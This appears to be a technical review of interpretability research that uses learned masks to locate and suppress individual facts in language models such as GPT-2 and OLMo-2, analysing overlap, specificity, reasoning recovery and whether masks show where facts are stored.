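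Some control facts may share a word with a target despite the filter. WordNet treats each sense of a word as a separate entity, so it has one entry for "region" as a location and another for "region" as the thing a district belongs to. If the filter compared senses rather than spellings, a target word could appear among the controls with another meaning. That would protect the word to some extent, but it would not test the facts closest to the target.

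The gap matters more because each mask covers a set of related facts. The 36 facts in the "fruit" set share only 11 head entities, so the mask suppresses about three facts per entity. It could do so by disrupting most of what the model predicts about wine or fruit. A mask could also suppress the "location" facts by making their seven answers less likely after any sentence about a place. The control facts contain none of these entities, so testing on them would reveal neither kind of damage.

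The experiment that comes closest to testing related facts split the CommonsenseQA facts into halves, with a mask for each half. Only one of the two masks hurt mainly its own half.

### What else could explain the loss of "A chart is a map"

Suppose a mask lowers the probability of "map" after "A chart is a". The model may have lost this one fact, or it may have become worse at producing the word "map", at handling the word "chart" or at completing IsA sentences in general. A set of prompts can distinguish these explanations. The table shows which predictions should get worse under each.

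| Prompt | Expected word | Only this fact lost | "Map" lost | "Chart" lost | IsA pattern lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chart is a | map | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| The hikers were lost without a | map | same | worse | same | same |
| The sailors used the chart to | navigate | same | same | worse | same |
| A crate is a kind of | box | same | same | same | worse |
| A street plan is a kind of | map | same | worse | same | worse |
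| A bar chart is a kind of | graph | same | same | worse | worse |

The published control results cover only the prompt about the crate. They make a broad loss of the IsA pattern unlikely, at least in GPT-2 small, but provide very little evidence about the words "map" and "chart". WikiText-2 must contain both words occasionally, but its average would barely change if the model could no longer use them.

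The last two rows of the table matter most. A mask could leave the model able to produce "map" in a story about hikers but unable to give it as a category. The model would then pass the hiker prompt but fail on the street plan as well as the chart. Detecting this requires testing another fact with the same answer and the same relation.

Since the suppression loss flattens the whole prediction, one should also check whether "graph" and "table" become less likely along with "map". The prompt is ambiguous because the WordNet sense is the kind of chart sailors use, while many readers would think of a bar chart. "A nautical chart is a" would be a fairer prompt for this fact.

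A real test would need several prompts per row, all with expected words to which the original model already assigns a reasonable probability. It would also need a random mask of the same size for comparison, and a mask trained on this fact alone, because with the published "representation" mask, a loss on the bar chart could come from the other eleven facts.

Removing a fact should also weaken some related facts. If a model no longer connects charts with maps, it should also be less likely to complete "One kind of map is a" with "chart". *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, removes one triplet and checks that unrelated facts within a few links of the head entity remain. It also tests the removed fact in reverse and through chains of several facts, where a correct answer would show that the fact is still accessible. The benchmark uses Wikidata for these stricter tests because a question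 such as which country has Paris as its capital has only one answer. ConceptNet and WordNet are harder to use in this way because a reversed question can have many answers, as with kinds of map.

### Damage to neighbouring facts in newer work

Newer studies of other interventions show that some of these alternative explanations are realistic. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one entity. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name.

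In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron in an early layer is linked to recall of facts about Barack Obama. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of those facts to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is normal recall, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently. Suppression had a similar entity-specific effect for 131 of 200 entities, though the evidence was weaker in the other six models tested.

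This intervention disrupted access to the entity Obama, but it would have looked like the removal of a single fact to a researcher who asked only where he was born and used Trump as the control. GPT-2 masks could similarly disrupt access to "chart" and still pass the published tests. The comparison is inexact because multiplying an activation by −3 is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. The entity neurons also lie almost entirely in early layers, which the GPT-2 masks leave alone, so a mask would have to produce a similar effect by disrupting how later layers use the information about the entity.

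Damage can also affect many facts that share a relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off neurons associated with one relation impairs recall of facts with that relation, and that the impairment grows with the number of neurons switched off. Some neurons serve several relations, including ones that have little in common. Recall of facts with other relations sometimes improves, which is another reason not to rely on averages, where gains and losses can cancel. In the WordNet experiments, the target and control facts all use IsA, so the control facts cannot reveal damage to other relations.

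Control facts may also protect their neighbours less well than one would hope. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined the weight changes that would make a model forget "The capital of France is Paris". By their measure, the same changes also unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. This figure is the similarity between the weight changes for the two facts, not how often the model would get the Spanish capital wrong.

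They then tried to preserve the Madrid fact by leaving unchanged the weights that mattered for a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome". When they selected single weights, this reduced the damage to the Madrid fact but did not eliminate it, because the pattern of weights for Rome did not quite match the one for Madrid. Selecting whole rows and columns worked better and cut the ratio of unwanted to intended forgetting from 33% to 5%.

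This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 results, where single weights were more selective than neurons. But Sondej and Yang adjusted weights slightly and used one control fact, whereas Bayazit and colleagues deleted weights and used thousands of control facts, which give much better information about which single weights to spare. Sondej and Yang's experiment still shows that protecting one fact does not necessarily protect a similar one, even when both are about capitals.

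Unlearning can also be too narrow. *RippleBench* (2025) measures how accuracy changes with distance from the material that a model was meant to forget. After unlearning with several methods, models did badly on the original questions about hazardous biology but much better on questions about immediately adjacent concepts. A GPT-2 mask that leaves neighbouring facts intact may likewise have suppressed little more than the training sentence. A test on neighbouring facts is therefore most informative alongside a test on new wordings of the target.

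The facts a mask is trained to protect can include ones closely related to the fact it suppresses. Elhelo and colleagues did this when they trained masks for single facts. For a mask that suppresses a country's official language, they added a question that names a landmark and asks for the capital of the country it is in, so the mask had to preserve another fact about a country while suppressing its language. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts changed accuracy on other countries' languages, and on the same fact in other question formats, by at most 8%.

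## Masks for one fact in one question format

The GPT-2 masks suppressed whole sets of related facts, which the researchers presented to the model as plain statements. In June 2026, Elhelo and colleagues applied the method to one fact in one question format at a time. For example, a mask might stop a model from answering "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, but the model should still pick Paris from a list of options and name Rome as the capital of Italy.

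Elhelo and colleagues wanted to test the common comparison of language models with knowledge bases. A well-designed database holds each fact once, and every query about that fact reads the same entry. If a model worked this way, removing the entry for France's capital would affect questions about it in every format. The researchers conclude that models encode the same fact separately for different question formats.

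The first version of their paper covers instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Gemma-2 model with 9 billion. In a later version, the researchers add the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and reply to two objections. All the models answer the chosen questions reliably before any weights are removed, whereas GPT-2 small had only a weak tendency to produce many of its target facts. The researchers count right and wrong answers instead of reporting perplexity, so their results show how often a right answer becomes a wrong one.

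### The same fact in different formats

The facts belong to five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, the country a landmark is in, the city where a company has its headquarters, and the instrument a person plays. The table shows the formats for (France, capital-of, Paris).

| Format | Example | Right answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris | about 0 |
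| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris | about 0 |
| Two-step question | What is the capital of the country that contains Bourg-la-Reine? | Paris | about 0 |
| Multiple choice | The open question with four numbered cities | the number next to Paris | 25% |
| Negated choice | Which of two numbered cities is not the capital of France? | the number next to the other city | 50% |
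| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | True | 50% |

The model has to produce the answer in the first three formats but only recognise it in the other three. Two-step questions exist for only three of the five relations.

The researchers wrote ten wordings for each format and relation, and dropped the three on which the model did worst. They trained the masks on five of the remaining wordings and tested them on the other two.

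A fact qualified only if the model met a score threshold on it in every question format. The threshold was 0.85 for multiple-choice and true-or-false formats and 0.75 for the others. For OLMo-2-7B, 23 facts about capitals, 22 about official languages and 17 about landmarks qualified. More facts about companies and musicians qualified than the researchers could process, so they used a random subset.

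For each fact, the researchers train one mask per question format, in random order. A mask can't select weights that an earlier mask for the same fact selected, so the masks for a fact are disjoint. Training all the masks for one fact takes about ten hours, but two facts can share a GPU, so each fact takes about 5 GPU-hours. The 437 facts in the three smaller models took about 2,200 GPU-hours in total.

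### A loss for each requirement

These masks have one entry for each neuron or attention head (a component, for short), not for each individual weight. The search turns a trainable number for each entry into a zero or a one, using the same threshold and straight-through estimator as the GPT-2 search, and runs for only 2,500 steps.

Let $p(f,t)$ be the intact model's probability for the first token of the right answer to fact $f$ in format $t$. Let $p_m(f,t)$ be the same probability after removing the components that mask $m$ selects. For a target fact $f^*$ in format $t^*$, here the capital of France as an open question, the necessity loss is

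$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \left(p_m(f^*,t^*) - \tau\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the chance level in the table. If the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss starts at 0.81. Removing components that reduce this to 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.04.

Unlike the suppression loss for GPT-2, this loss lowers the probability of only the right answer, so the model may confidently name a wrong city. For questions where the model chooses between answers, a second term raises the combined probability of the wrong ones to $1-\tau$ so that the model chooses wrongly. Without this term, a mask could succeed by ruining the model's ability to answer in that format at all.

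The sufficiency loss requires that the selected components carry enough information to produce the answer. The test has three steps:

1. Run the intact model on "What is the capital city of France?" and save the activations of the selected components.
2. Replace "France" with meaningless letters such as "xx", which take up the same number of tokens, and run the model on the new prompt.
3. During that run, overwrite the activations of the selected components with the saved ones.

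This kind of overwriting is called activation patching. If $\tilde p_m$ is the probability of "Paris" in the patched run, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \left(\tilde p_m(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*)\right)^2$$

Elhelo and colleagues report the share of the lost accuracy that the patch restores, which they call the reconstruction rate. Suppose the model answers 90% of the original prompts correctly, 10% of the prompts with meaningless letters, and 74% after patching. The patch has restored 64 of the 80 lost percentage points, so the reconstruction rate is 80%. The rate exceeds 100% if the patched model does better than it did on the original prompts.

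The specificity loss protects other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \underset{f' \neq f^*}{\text{mean}}\left(p_m(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\right)^2 + \sum_{t' \neq t^*}\left(p_m(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\right)^2$$

The mean is taken over open questions about the capitals of Italy and other countries, and the sum is taken over the remaining question formats for France. Two corresponding terms apply to patching, so the selected components should not restore Italy's capital in an open question or France's capital in a multiple-choice question.

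The last loss is the share of neurons that the mask selects plus the share of heads it selects. Its weight is 10, and the other losses each have a weight of 1. Selecting 1% of the neurons therefore adds 0.1 to the total loss, while improving the necessity loss can reduce the total by up to 1. The models have hundreds of times more neurons than heads, so selecting one head adds as much to the loss as selecting hundreds of neurons.

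### Removing and restoring an answer

The researchers present facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B as a representative case. Removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89% of its original value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other countries' languages in the same format changed by at most 8%. Patching restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was replaced.

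The researchers kept the wordings behind these results out of mask training, along with the other countries in the test. The results are therefore better evidence of a general effect than the main GPT-2 results, for which Bayazit and colleagues used the same target sentences in training and testing.

How much a 29% drop matters depends on the format, because guessing is right more often in some formats than in others. The smallest drops are typically in the negated choice, where guessing gives 50%. If a model goes from 100% correct to 71% there, it has lost 58% of its advantage over guessing. A mask with this effect still leaves a good part of the ability in place, so it evidently isolates only some of what the model uses for the fact in that format.

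The table compares this case with Gemma-2-27B, on which the researchers tested 21 capitals and 21 official languages.

| | OLMo-2-7B, languages | Gemma-2-27B, capitals and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on the target | 29% to 89% | 10% to 93% |
| Change on other facts or formats | at most 8% | at most 2% |
| Accuracy restored on the target by patching | 69% to 102% | 49% to 100% |
| Accuracy restored on other facts or formats | small or slightly negative | −10% to 17%, with one exception |

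The exception was official languages, where patching the components selected for filling in the blank also restored 45% of the accuracy on open questions. Some sharing between these formats is unsurprising, since both require the model to produce the name of the language.

The larger model shows less damage elsewhere, but in at least one format the mask hardly affected its target either. The researchers also multiplied the sparsity loss by 100 for Gemma-2-27B, instead of the 10 they used for the smaller model. At that weight, selecting 1% of the neurons adds as much to the total loss as the necessity loss can ever take away, which may have kept some masks too small to work. The run shows that the method still works at 27 billion parameters, but not that specificity improves with scale.

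The tests rule out some simpler explanations for why the model loses an answer. If the mask for the open question had only stopped the model from producing the word "Paris", the model would also have done worse at filling in the blank. If the mask had disrupted open questions in general, the model would have done worse on open questions about other countries. Official languages provide a further check, because several countries share Spanish as their only official language.

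It is less clear whether the model has lost one fact about France or most of its ability to answer open questions about France. The other facts in the specificity loss share the target's relation but concern different countries. Masks for capitals and languages also had to preserve a two-step question about a different relation, which gives some protection against the broader loss. Applying the mask for the capital and asking the model directly for the official language of France could settle this.

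### How many neurons, and how many they share

Because masks for one fact may not overlap, they pick out separate components even if the model would not naturally use separate ones. In the later version of the paper, the researchers therefore trained the masks again without this rule. The new masks suppressed and restored their targets about as well as before and still hardly overlapped. For the same fact in two formats, the average overlap was 0.006 for heads and 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

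The overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Its chance level also allows a rough estimate of how many neurons the masks select. If two random sets each contain a share $d$ of all neurons, then a share $d^2$ is in both and a share $2d - d^2$ is in at least one. The expected overlap is

$$J \approx \frac{d^2}{2d-d^2} = \frac{d}{2-d}$$

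An overlap of 0.004 implies a density of about 0.8%. This is an estimate from a rounded average over several models, not a direct count. If the masks concentrate in certain layers, the density is about 0.8% in those layers and lower in the model as a whole.

OLMo-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons, so a density of 0.8% would mean about 2,800 of them. Each neuron has 12,288 weights across the three feed-forward matrices, so a mask for one fact in one format would cover about 35 million weights. That is about half a percent of the model, but far larger than a database entry.

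An overlap of 0.05 is low but well above chance. Two masks of equal size with this overlap share about 9.5% of their neurons. At the estimated density, that is about 270 of 2,800 neurons, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The researchers describe this as a very small shared core. If removing only those shared neurons impaired the model's recall of the fact in both formats, the core would be more important than its size suggests.

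The specificity loss also reduces overlap between the masks, even without a rule against it. If a neuron is essential to recalling the capital of France in every format, selecting it for the open question would also damage the multiple-choice answer, so the loss discourages selecting it. Low overlap between the masks is therefore partly a result of the losses. The masks show that format-specific components exist, but not how many components the formats share, because the search tends to exclude shared ones.

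Attention heads seem to play a minor part. In Gemma-2-9B, none of the masks trained without the overlap rule included any. The penalty for selecting a head may partly explain this, since Gemma-2-9B has nearly 900 neurons for each head.

### The entanglement score

Some facts were easier to suppress cleanly in one format than in another. To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues define an entanglement score that averages three numbers:

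$$\text{Ent} = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other facts}} + \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other formats}}\right]$$

The researchers first rescale each accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the relative drop in accuracy on the target, and the other two terms are average changes, in either direction, on everything the mask should not have affected.

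Suppose accuracy on a multiple-choice question about the capital of France falls from 100% to 40%. Chance is 25%, so the rescaled accuracy falls from 1 to $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.2$. If the other capitals change by 0.04 on average and the other formats by 0.10, the mask's score is $(0.2+0.04+0.10)/3$, or about 0.11, where 0 is perfect.

Averaged over the three smaller models and all five relations, the scores were 0.09 for two-step questions, 0.12 for open questions, 0.13 for fill-in-the-blank questions, 0.15 for multiple choice, 0.24 for negated choice and 0.25 for true-or-false questions. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that facts in formats that only require recognition are more entangled with other facts and formats.

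This is a reasonable reading, but a high score can mean either that the mask harmed other answers or that it barely harmed its target. A mask that removed nothing would score 0.33, because the first term would be 1 and the other two 0. A mask that lowered the target by only a quarter and damaged nothing else would score 0.25, the same as the average for true-or-false questions.

The researchers also treat weak suppression as a sign of entanglement, since the specificity loss stops a mask from selecting components that other answers need. They may well be right, but the search could also fail for other reasons, for example because it had too few training steps or because the model has several routes to the same answer within one format. Separate averages for the three terms would show how much each contributes.

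In a second comparison, on capitals and languages in OLMo-2-7B, the researchers protected only one other format at a time. Scores averaged 0.06 to 0.12 for formats that require the model to produce an answer and 0.11 to 0.25 for formats that require recognition. The difference between the two groups therefore does not depend on protecting all the other formats at once.

### Reasoning around the missing components

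All the results so far are for direct answers. The researchers also let the models write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before answering, with the same components removed. If a model has other ways to reach a fact, it might use them while reasoning.

One example uses landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the components for the format being tested lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but lowered accuracy after reasoning by only 12% to 30%, so the model recovered much of the loss by reasoning. This matters for any claim that a mask makes a model forget, because a user could get the answer back by asking the model to think step by step.

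Elhelo and colleagues then removed components that belonged to a different format, choosing for each fact the format whose removal did the most harm. Accuracy fell by at most 8% when the model answered directly, and by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. They take this as evidence that reasoning draws on the encodings for several formats, so it can survive the loss of one but is affected by damage to any of them.

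The recovery is convincing evidence that the fact remains available. When a model writes a sentence about the landmark in its reasoning, it in effect changes the format of the question, and it can then read the country's name from its own text.

The additional damage from removing other formats' components could also come from a general disruption of the model's reasoning, since the specificity loss protected only direct answers. Reasoning also takes many more tokens, and the damaged network can make an error at each one. Choosing the most harmful format for each fact then exaggerates the effect of these errors. A control could remove the same number of random neurons from the same layers, several times per fact, and keep the worst result. This would show how much of the 11% to 31% is due to general fragility.

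### Separate components or separate encodings

For each fact and question format, the researchers find a group of components that is necessary, sufficient and specific. They then argue that these groups are neither artifacts of the search nor general machinery for answering in a given format. They infer that, if both points hold, the model encodes the fact separately for each format rather than reading it from one shared store.

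The finding is well supported within the tested formats. The word "necessary" is a little strong for a group whose removal lowers accuracy by 10% or 29%, but most of the effects are larger, and they appear in all the models and relations.

The masks might be artifacts of the search, because a large network contains so many possible groups of neurons that a flexible enough search might find one with almost any effect. The researchers reply that they measured all the results with a fixed procedure, on wordings and facts not used in the search. This answers the objection that the masks merely fit the training prompts.

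Finding a mask that suppresses a fact in only one question format does not establish that the model itself separates the formats. The specificity loss defined which formats the search should separate, and every format in the test was also in the loss. One could run the same search on a trivial distinction, such as whether a question begins with "Please". If a mask could suppress the capital of France only for the polite questions, including new wordings, the same reasoning would imply that the model has a separate encoding of the fact for polite questions. If the search failed, the case that the model itself separates the original formats would be much stronger.

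It would also help to leave one format out of the loss. If a mask for the open question left the model able to answer the multiple-choice version without being trained to do so, that would be strong evidence that the two formats rely on separate subnetworks.

A model might store a fact once but use different components to turn it into an answer in each question format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes such components in Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model. In multiple-choice questions, its "Correct Letter" heads attend from the last position in the prompt to the label of the correct option.

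The later version of the paper addresses this possibility. Removing the general readout for a format would impair the model's recall of all facts in that format, while removing the shared store would impair its recall of the fact in all formats. Neither happens, so whatever the mask removes must depend on both the fact and the format together.

This rules out the two simplest versions of a shared store, but another is still possible. Suppose an early part of the network retrieves "Paris" whenever a prompt asks about the capital of France. Some later neurons that help produce the answer respond only when "Paris" has been retrieved and the prompt is an open question, and others do the same for multiple choice. Removing the neurons for open questions would harm only that fact in that format, even though the network retrieves "Paris" in a single place.

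Patching does not rule out this arrangement. The saved activations come from a run with "France" in the prompt, so they already contain the results of any earlier retrieval. Inserting them into the run on the "xx" prompt can restore "Paris" even if the selected neurons' weights only pass those results on. The experiment shows that the activations are sufficient to restore the answer, but not that those neurons' weights store the fact.

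The researchers anticipate this too, and argue that the distinction between storage and readout does not affect their conclusion because a readout specific to one fact already encodes which fact it serves. That is fair if "encoding" means any components the model relies on for one fact in one format, but it does not support a claim about storage, because the neurons that pass on "Paris" could be separate while the retrieval is shared.

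The first version of the paper attributed the models' inconsistent answers to how knowledge is "stored rather than accessed". The later version drops this phrase but still describes storage as organised at least partly by format.

A direct test would be to reverse one term of the loss and search for components whose removal suppresses the capital of France in every format while sparing other countries. If a small group of components did this, the formats would share an important part, which the existing masks would have missed because the specificity loss steered the search away from it. Yona and colleagues linked one neuron to Barack Obama, which suggests that such shared parts exist for some entities, though that neuron affects many facts about him rather than one.

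The researchers note that they did not determine how many groups of components encode a fact, within one format or across several. A model might have several groups, any one of which is enough for it to answer the open question about France. The search would find one of them, and a second search might find another.

This affects how to interpret the overlap of 0.05 between formats. The natural comparison is the overlap between two masks for the same fact and format, trained from different random starts. An overlap of 0.5 there would show that format matters, whereas another 0.05 would mean that the masks differ because of the search and not the format. The GPT-2 results do not settle which to expect, since weight masks from different starts had almost nothing in common but neuron masks had a good deal. The researchers propose a related experiment that would repeat the search within one format,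 excluding the components already found, to see whether another working group turns up.

The paper also has evidence from training that does not depend on masks. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training) of OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. If the model uses the same stored copy of a fact for every question format, then once it can retrieve the fact in one format, it should also retrieve it in any other format it has already mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it did not do so by the expected checkpoint.

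A shared store could still explain some of these cases if facts grow stronger gradually. A weak association between France and Paris may be enough to choose Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, but not to produce the name unaided. Failures were more common in the direction this predicts. When a model first retrieved a fact through multiple choice or a negated choice, the fact appeared on time in other formats, apart from true-or-false questions, in only 3% to 42% of cases. The rate was 40% to 90% for facts first retrieved in a format that requires the model to produce the answer. The researchers agree that recognising an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it. But a simple difference in difficulty explains less well why many facts in the second group also failed to appear on time in other formats.

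**Well-known facts.** Each fact had to pass in every format, so the masks cover only knowledge that the models could already use in many ways. In the first version of the paper, the researchers call this a strong test, because such facts are most likely to behave like entries in a knowledge base.

The selection could also work in the other direction. A model's training data probably includes the fact that Paris is the capital of France in statements, quizzes and lists of options, so the model could have learned separate routes to the answer. The data may mention an obscure company's headquarters in only one kind of sentence. If the model learned only one route to a fact, a mask for the open question would also damage recall in other formats, or the model would fail in those formats even without the mask. The filter removes facts that the model can use in some formats but not in others, so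 the mask experiments can't show whether separate components develop for all facts or only for those that appear many times in training.

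## Whether a mask shows where a fact is stored

If removing half a million weights weakens GPT-2's association between charts and maps, it is tempting to conclude that those weights contain the association. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- The information itself is gone, and the mask has not just blocked its way to the output.
- No other set of weights would have done equally well. If removing a different set also suppresses the fact, the first set is not its only location.
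- The search would have failed if the weights open to it had not contained the fact.

A small network shows how the first two assumptions can fail. Suppose three weights in a row carry the signal from "chart" to "map", so the output is $w_1 w_2 w_3 x$, and each weight is 1. Setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero. Three masks that each remove a different weight would therefore all suppress the fact, and each removed weight would be necessary. If training had stored the link between the two words in $w_1$ and the other two weights only passed the signal on, two of the three masks would identify the wrong weight.

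### Overlap between masks

The second assumption is the easiest to check. If only the weights found by one search hold the facts, a search from a different random seed should find the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues compared masks from three seeds for each of three WordNet sets in GPT-2 small. On average, only 3.7% of the weights that appeared in any of a set's three masks appeared in all three.

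That overlap is low, but far above chance. If three random masks remove fractions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ of $n$ weights, they have on average $n\,d_1 d_2 d_3$ weights in common. The three masks for "communication" remove 422,020, 311,011 and 343,831 of the 42.5 million maskable weights, so random masks of the same sizes would share about 25 weights. The learned masks share 34,156, partly because they all concentrate in the same parts of the network, but random masks with the same density in each part would still share only about 60.

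The shared weights might therefore seem to be where the facts are stored, which can be tested by comparing masks for different facts. Bayazit and colleagues grouped the same nine masks by seed instead of by fact set and found an average three-way overlap of about 3.6%. Their published counts also let us compare two masks at a time, which is less strict than requiring a weight to appear in all three.

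| Masks compared | Overlap of three masks | Overlap of two masks | Two random masks of the same sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different seeds | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Different facts, same seed | 3.6% | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Two masks share about a fifth of their weights, whether they are for the same facts or different ones. The overlap is highest in the attention matrices of the last block, but it is no more specific to the facts there. In that block's output matrix, the overlap among three masks is 10 to 11% when they are for the same facts and 12 to 15% when they are for different facts. The search evidently tends to select certain weights regardless of the facts it is given.

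The masks for different facts came from the same seed, which may have given them the same random noise and the same order of control texts during training, and this could have raised their overlap. If so, the nearly equal overlaps in the table would mean that sharing the facts matters about as much as sharing the seed, not that it makes no difference. Comparing masks that differ in both facts and seed would settle the question, and the nine existing masks contain 18 such pairs. An overlap of about 11% in those pairs would mean that the facts have no visible influence on which weights recur, while an overlap of only 3% would mean that they have a considerable influence.

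Two masks that have few weights in common may still target the same neurons, since they can disable a neuron by removing different weights from it.

The neuron masks are consistent with this possibility. Three neuron masks for the same facts have 34 to 44% of their combined weights in common, while random masks concentrated in the same matrices would share well under 1%. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the overlap is high partly because neuron masks remove more of the model and partly because the solution may be closer to unique when masking neurons. However, they compared masks for different facts only at the weight level, so the shared neurons could be specific to the target facts or could be ones the search removes for any set of IsA facts.

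### Removing the shared weights and the combined weights

If the weights that recur across seeds stored the facts and the rest were noise, removing only the recurring weights should suppress the facts. Bayazit and colleagues tried this, and in a separate test removed every weight that appeared in at least one of the three masks. The table gives their average results for the three WordNet sets. Before any removal, perplexity was 168 on the target facts, 73 on the control facts and 38 on WikiText-2.

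| Weights removed | Share removed | Rise, target facts | Rise, control facts | Rise, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in one mask | 1.2% | 379 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Those in at least one of three masks | 3.1% | 1,984 | 44.9 | 4.7 |
| Those in at least two | 0.5% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Those in all three | 0.1% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the weights that appear in all three masks hardly suppresses the target facts. Perplexity rises by about 5% on the target facts, 5% on the control facts and 6% on WikiText-2, so these weights look more like generally useful ones than the place where the target facts are stored.

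Removing only the weights shared by every mask also hurts performance on WikiText-2 more than removing a complete mask. Removing the mask's other weights must therefore offset some of the harm. The earlier finding that restoring removed weights at random initially makes the model worse suggests the same.

Combining the three masks suppresses the facts much more than a single mask does, so the masks cannot each have completely removed the only copy of the facts. A single mask multiplies the perplexity on the target facts by about 3.3, so three that worked independently should multiply it by about 34. The combined mask multiplies it by only 13. If backup copies took over whenever another copy was missing, the suppression would be small until the last copy was gone and then larger than the separate effects predict. The result fits better with masks that weaken partly the same and partly different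 contributions to the answer. This is only a rough indication, because average perplexity depends heavily on the worst cases.

Bayazit and colleagues note that applying the combined mask harms the model's performance on the control facts and WikiText-2 about as much as removing the same number of weights at random, but still suppresses the target facts far more.

These results for different seeds are identical, to the last decimal, to those in the table for a second experiment, in which Bayazit and colleagues combined masks for three different fact sets from the same seed. This is expected for the single masks, since both experiments use the same nine, but very unlikely for the combined masks, which contain different weights in the two experiments. The shares of removed weights don't show which results are genuine, because the published counts round to 3.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% in both cases.

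One of the two sets of results is probably a copying error, which remains in the version published at EMNLP 2024. If the numbers belong to the masks for different facts, the small effect of the shared weights would be unsurprising, because there is little reason to expect weights common to three unrelated sets of facts to store any one of those sets.

The finding that combined masks suppress facts more, and their shared parts less, does not rest entirely on the doubtful table. The neuron masks give some independent support, because their results appear only in the experiment with different seeds. Removing every neuron that appeared in at least one of the three masks raised perplexity on the target facts by 2,743, compared with 396 for a single mask. Removing only the neurons shared by all three had a much weaker effect than removing a single mask, although they made up more than half of each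 mask.

### Removing more weights at random

A mask might suppress facts because the remaining weights happen to cancel out the signal for the right answer. Bayazit and colleagues call a subnetwork found this way spurious. They reasoned that removing more weights at random would disrupt the cancellation and bring the facts back.

The facts did not noticeably return, and in the published paper Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks are not arbitrary. In the first version, from 2023, they were more cautious about one of the three sets. They reported that the mask for "communication" had raised perplexity by 166, but that the rise shrank to about 60 once 8% of the weights were gone, which was still larger than with a random mask. They acknowledged that the suppression "may have overfit to a particular configuration". The published version leaves this passage out.

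The typical probability of the right answer was 1.04% in the intact model, 0.38% with the mask, and 0.64% after another three million weights were removed. The additional removals therefore undid about half of the suppression, measured on a logarithmic scale. This run had the strongest suppression of the three on "communication", so the mask was not an unusually weak one.

The other two masks held up better, which makes a delicate balance less likely for them. But this test cannot distinguish a missing fact from a blocked one, because random removals can weaken a route further but do not tend to reopen it. In the network with three weights in a row, a mask on $w_3$ would still suppress the fact after any number of further removals, even if the fact were in $w_1$.

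### Masks trained to state the facts

The case for storage would be stronger if the removed weights could also produce the facts by themselves. The additional loss that Bayazit and colleagues tried for this purpose has the following form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\sum_{x}\log f(x,\, m \odot \theta)$$

Here $f(x, m\odot\theta)$ is the probability of the right word for fact $x$ when only the selected weights remain in the upper half of the model. The next table shows the effect of removing the weights found with the standard losses, with this loss alone, and with all the losses together. It covers the same three WordNet sets, with two seeds each, and gives the range across runs in brackets.

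| Search | Share removed | Rise, target facts | Rise, control facts | Rise, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.4% | 378 (74 to 835) | 1.6 (−0.7 to 4.0) | 0.5 |
| Stating the facts only | 0.2% | 154 (105 to 181) | 83.5 (−4.2 to 234.9) | 4.0 |
| Both combined | 4.3% | 909 (107 to 2,422) | −0.5 (−4.7 to 5.1) | 1.0 |

Only about 85,000 weights are selected for stating the facts, and the model needs them. But removing them roughly doubles perplexity on both the target and the control facts, so on average they are not specific to the targets. The wide range on the control facts shows that the removal did them little or no harm in at least one run and a great deal in another.

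This is partly because nothing in the search protects the control facts. A subnetwork that has to state facts on its own also needs the weights used to complete sentences in general, and removing those weights impairs the model's recall of every fact. A sufficient set of weights is therefore likely to include many that have nothing to do with the particular facts.

The search may also create the ability to state the facts instead of finding it. Masks in the *Piggyback* study could make a network with random weights recognise birds. Here, there are about $2^{880{,}000}$ ways to choose 85,000 weights out of 42.5 million, so the choice of weights can carry about 880,000 bits of information. Naming the right words for 16 facts takes only about 250 bits, so a mask could in principle supply the answers even if the selected weights had never encoded them.

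Searching for a subnetwork that is both necessary and sufficient for a fact produces a much larger one. The combined search removes 4.3% of the weights, more than the other two searches together. If a compact store with both properties existed, the combined search would ideally find it at close to the size of the standard mask. It didn't, but this is not conclusive because the searches often miss better masks. Still, the result gives no evidence that the weights the model needs for a fact are the same ones that can produce it.

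### More than one route to the same fact

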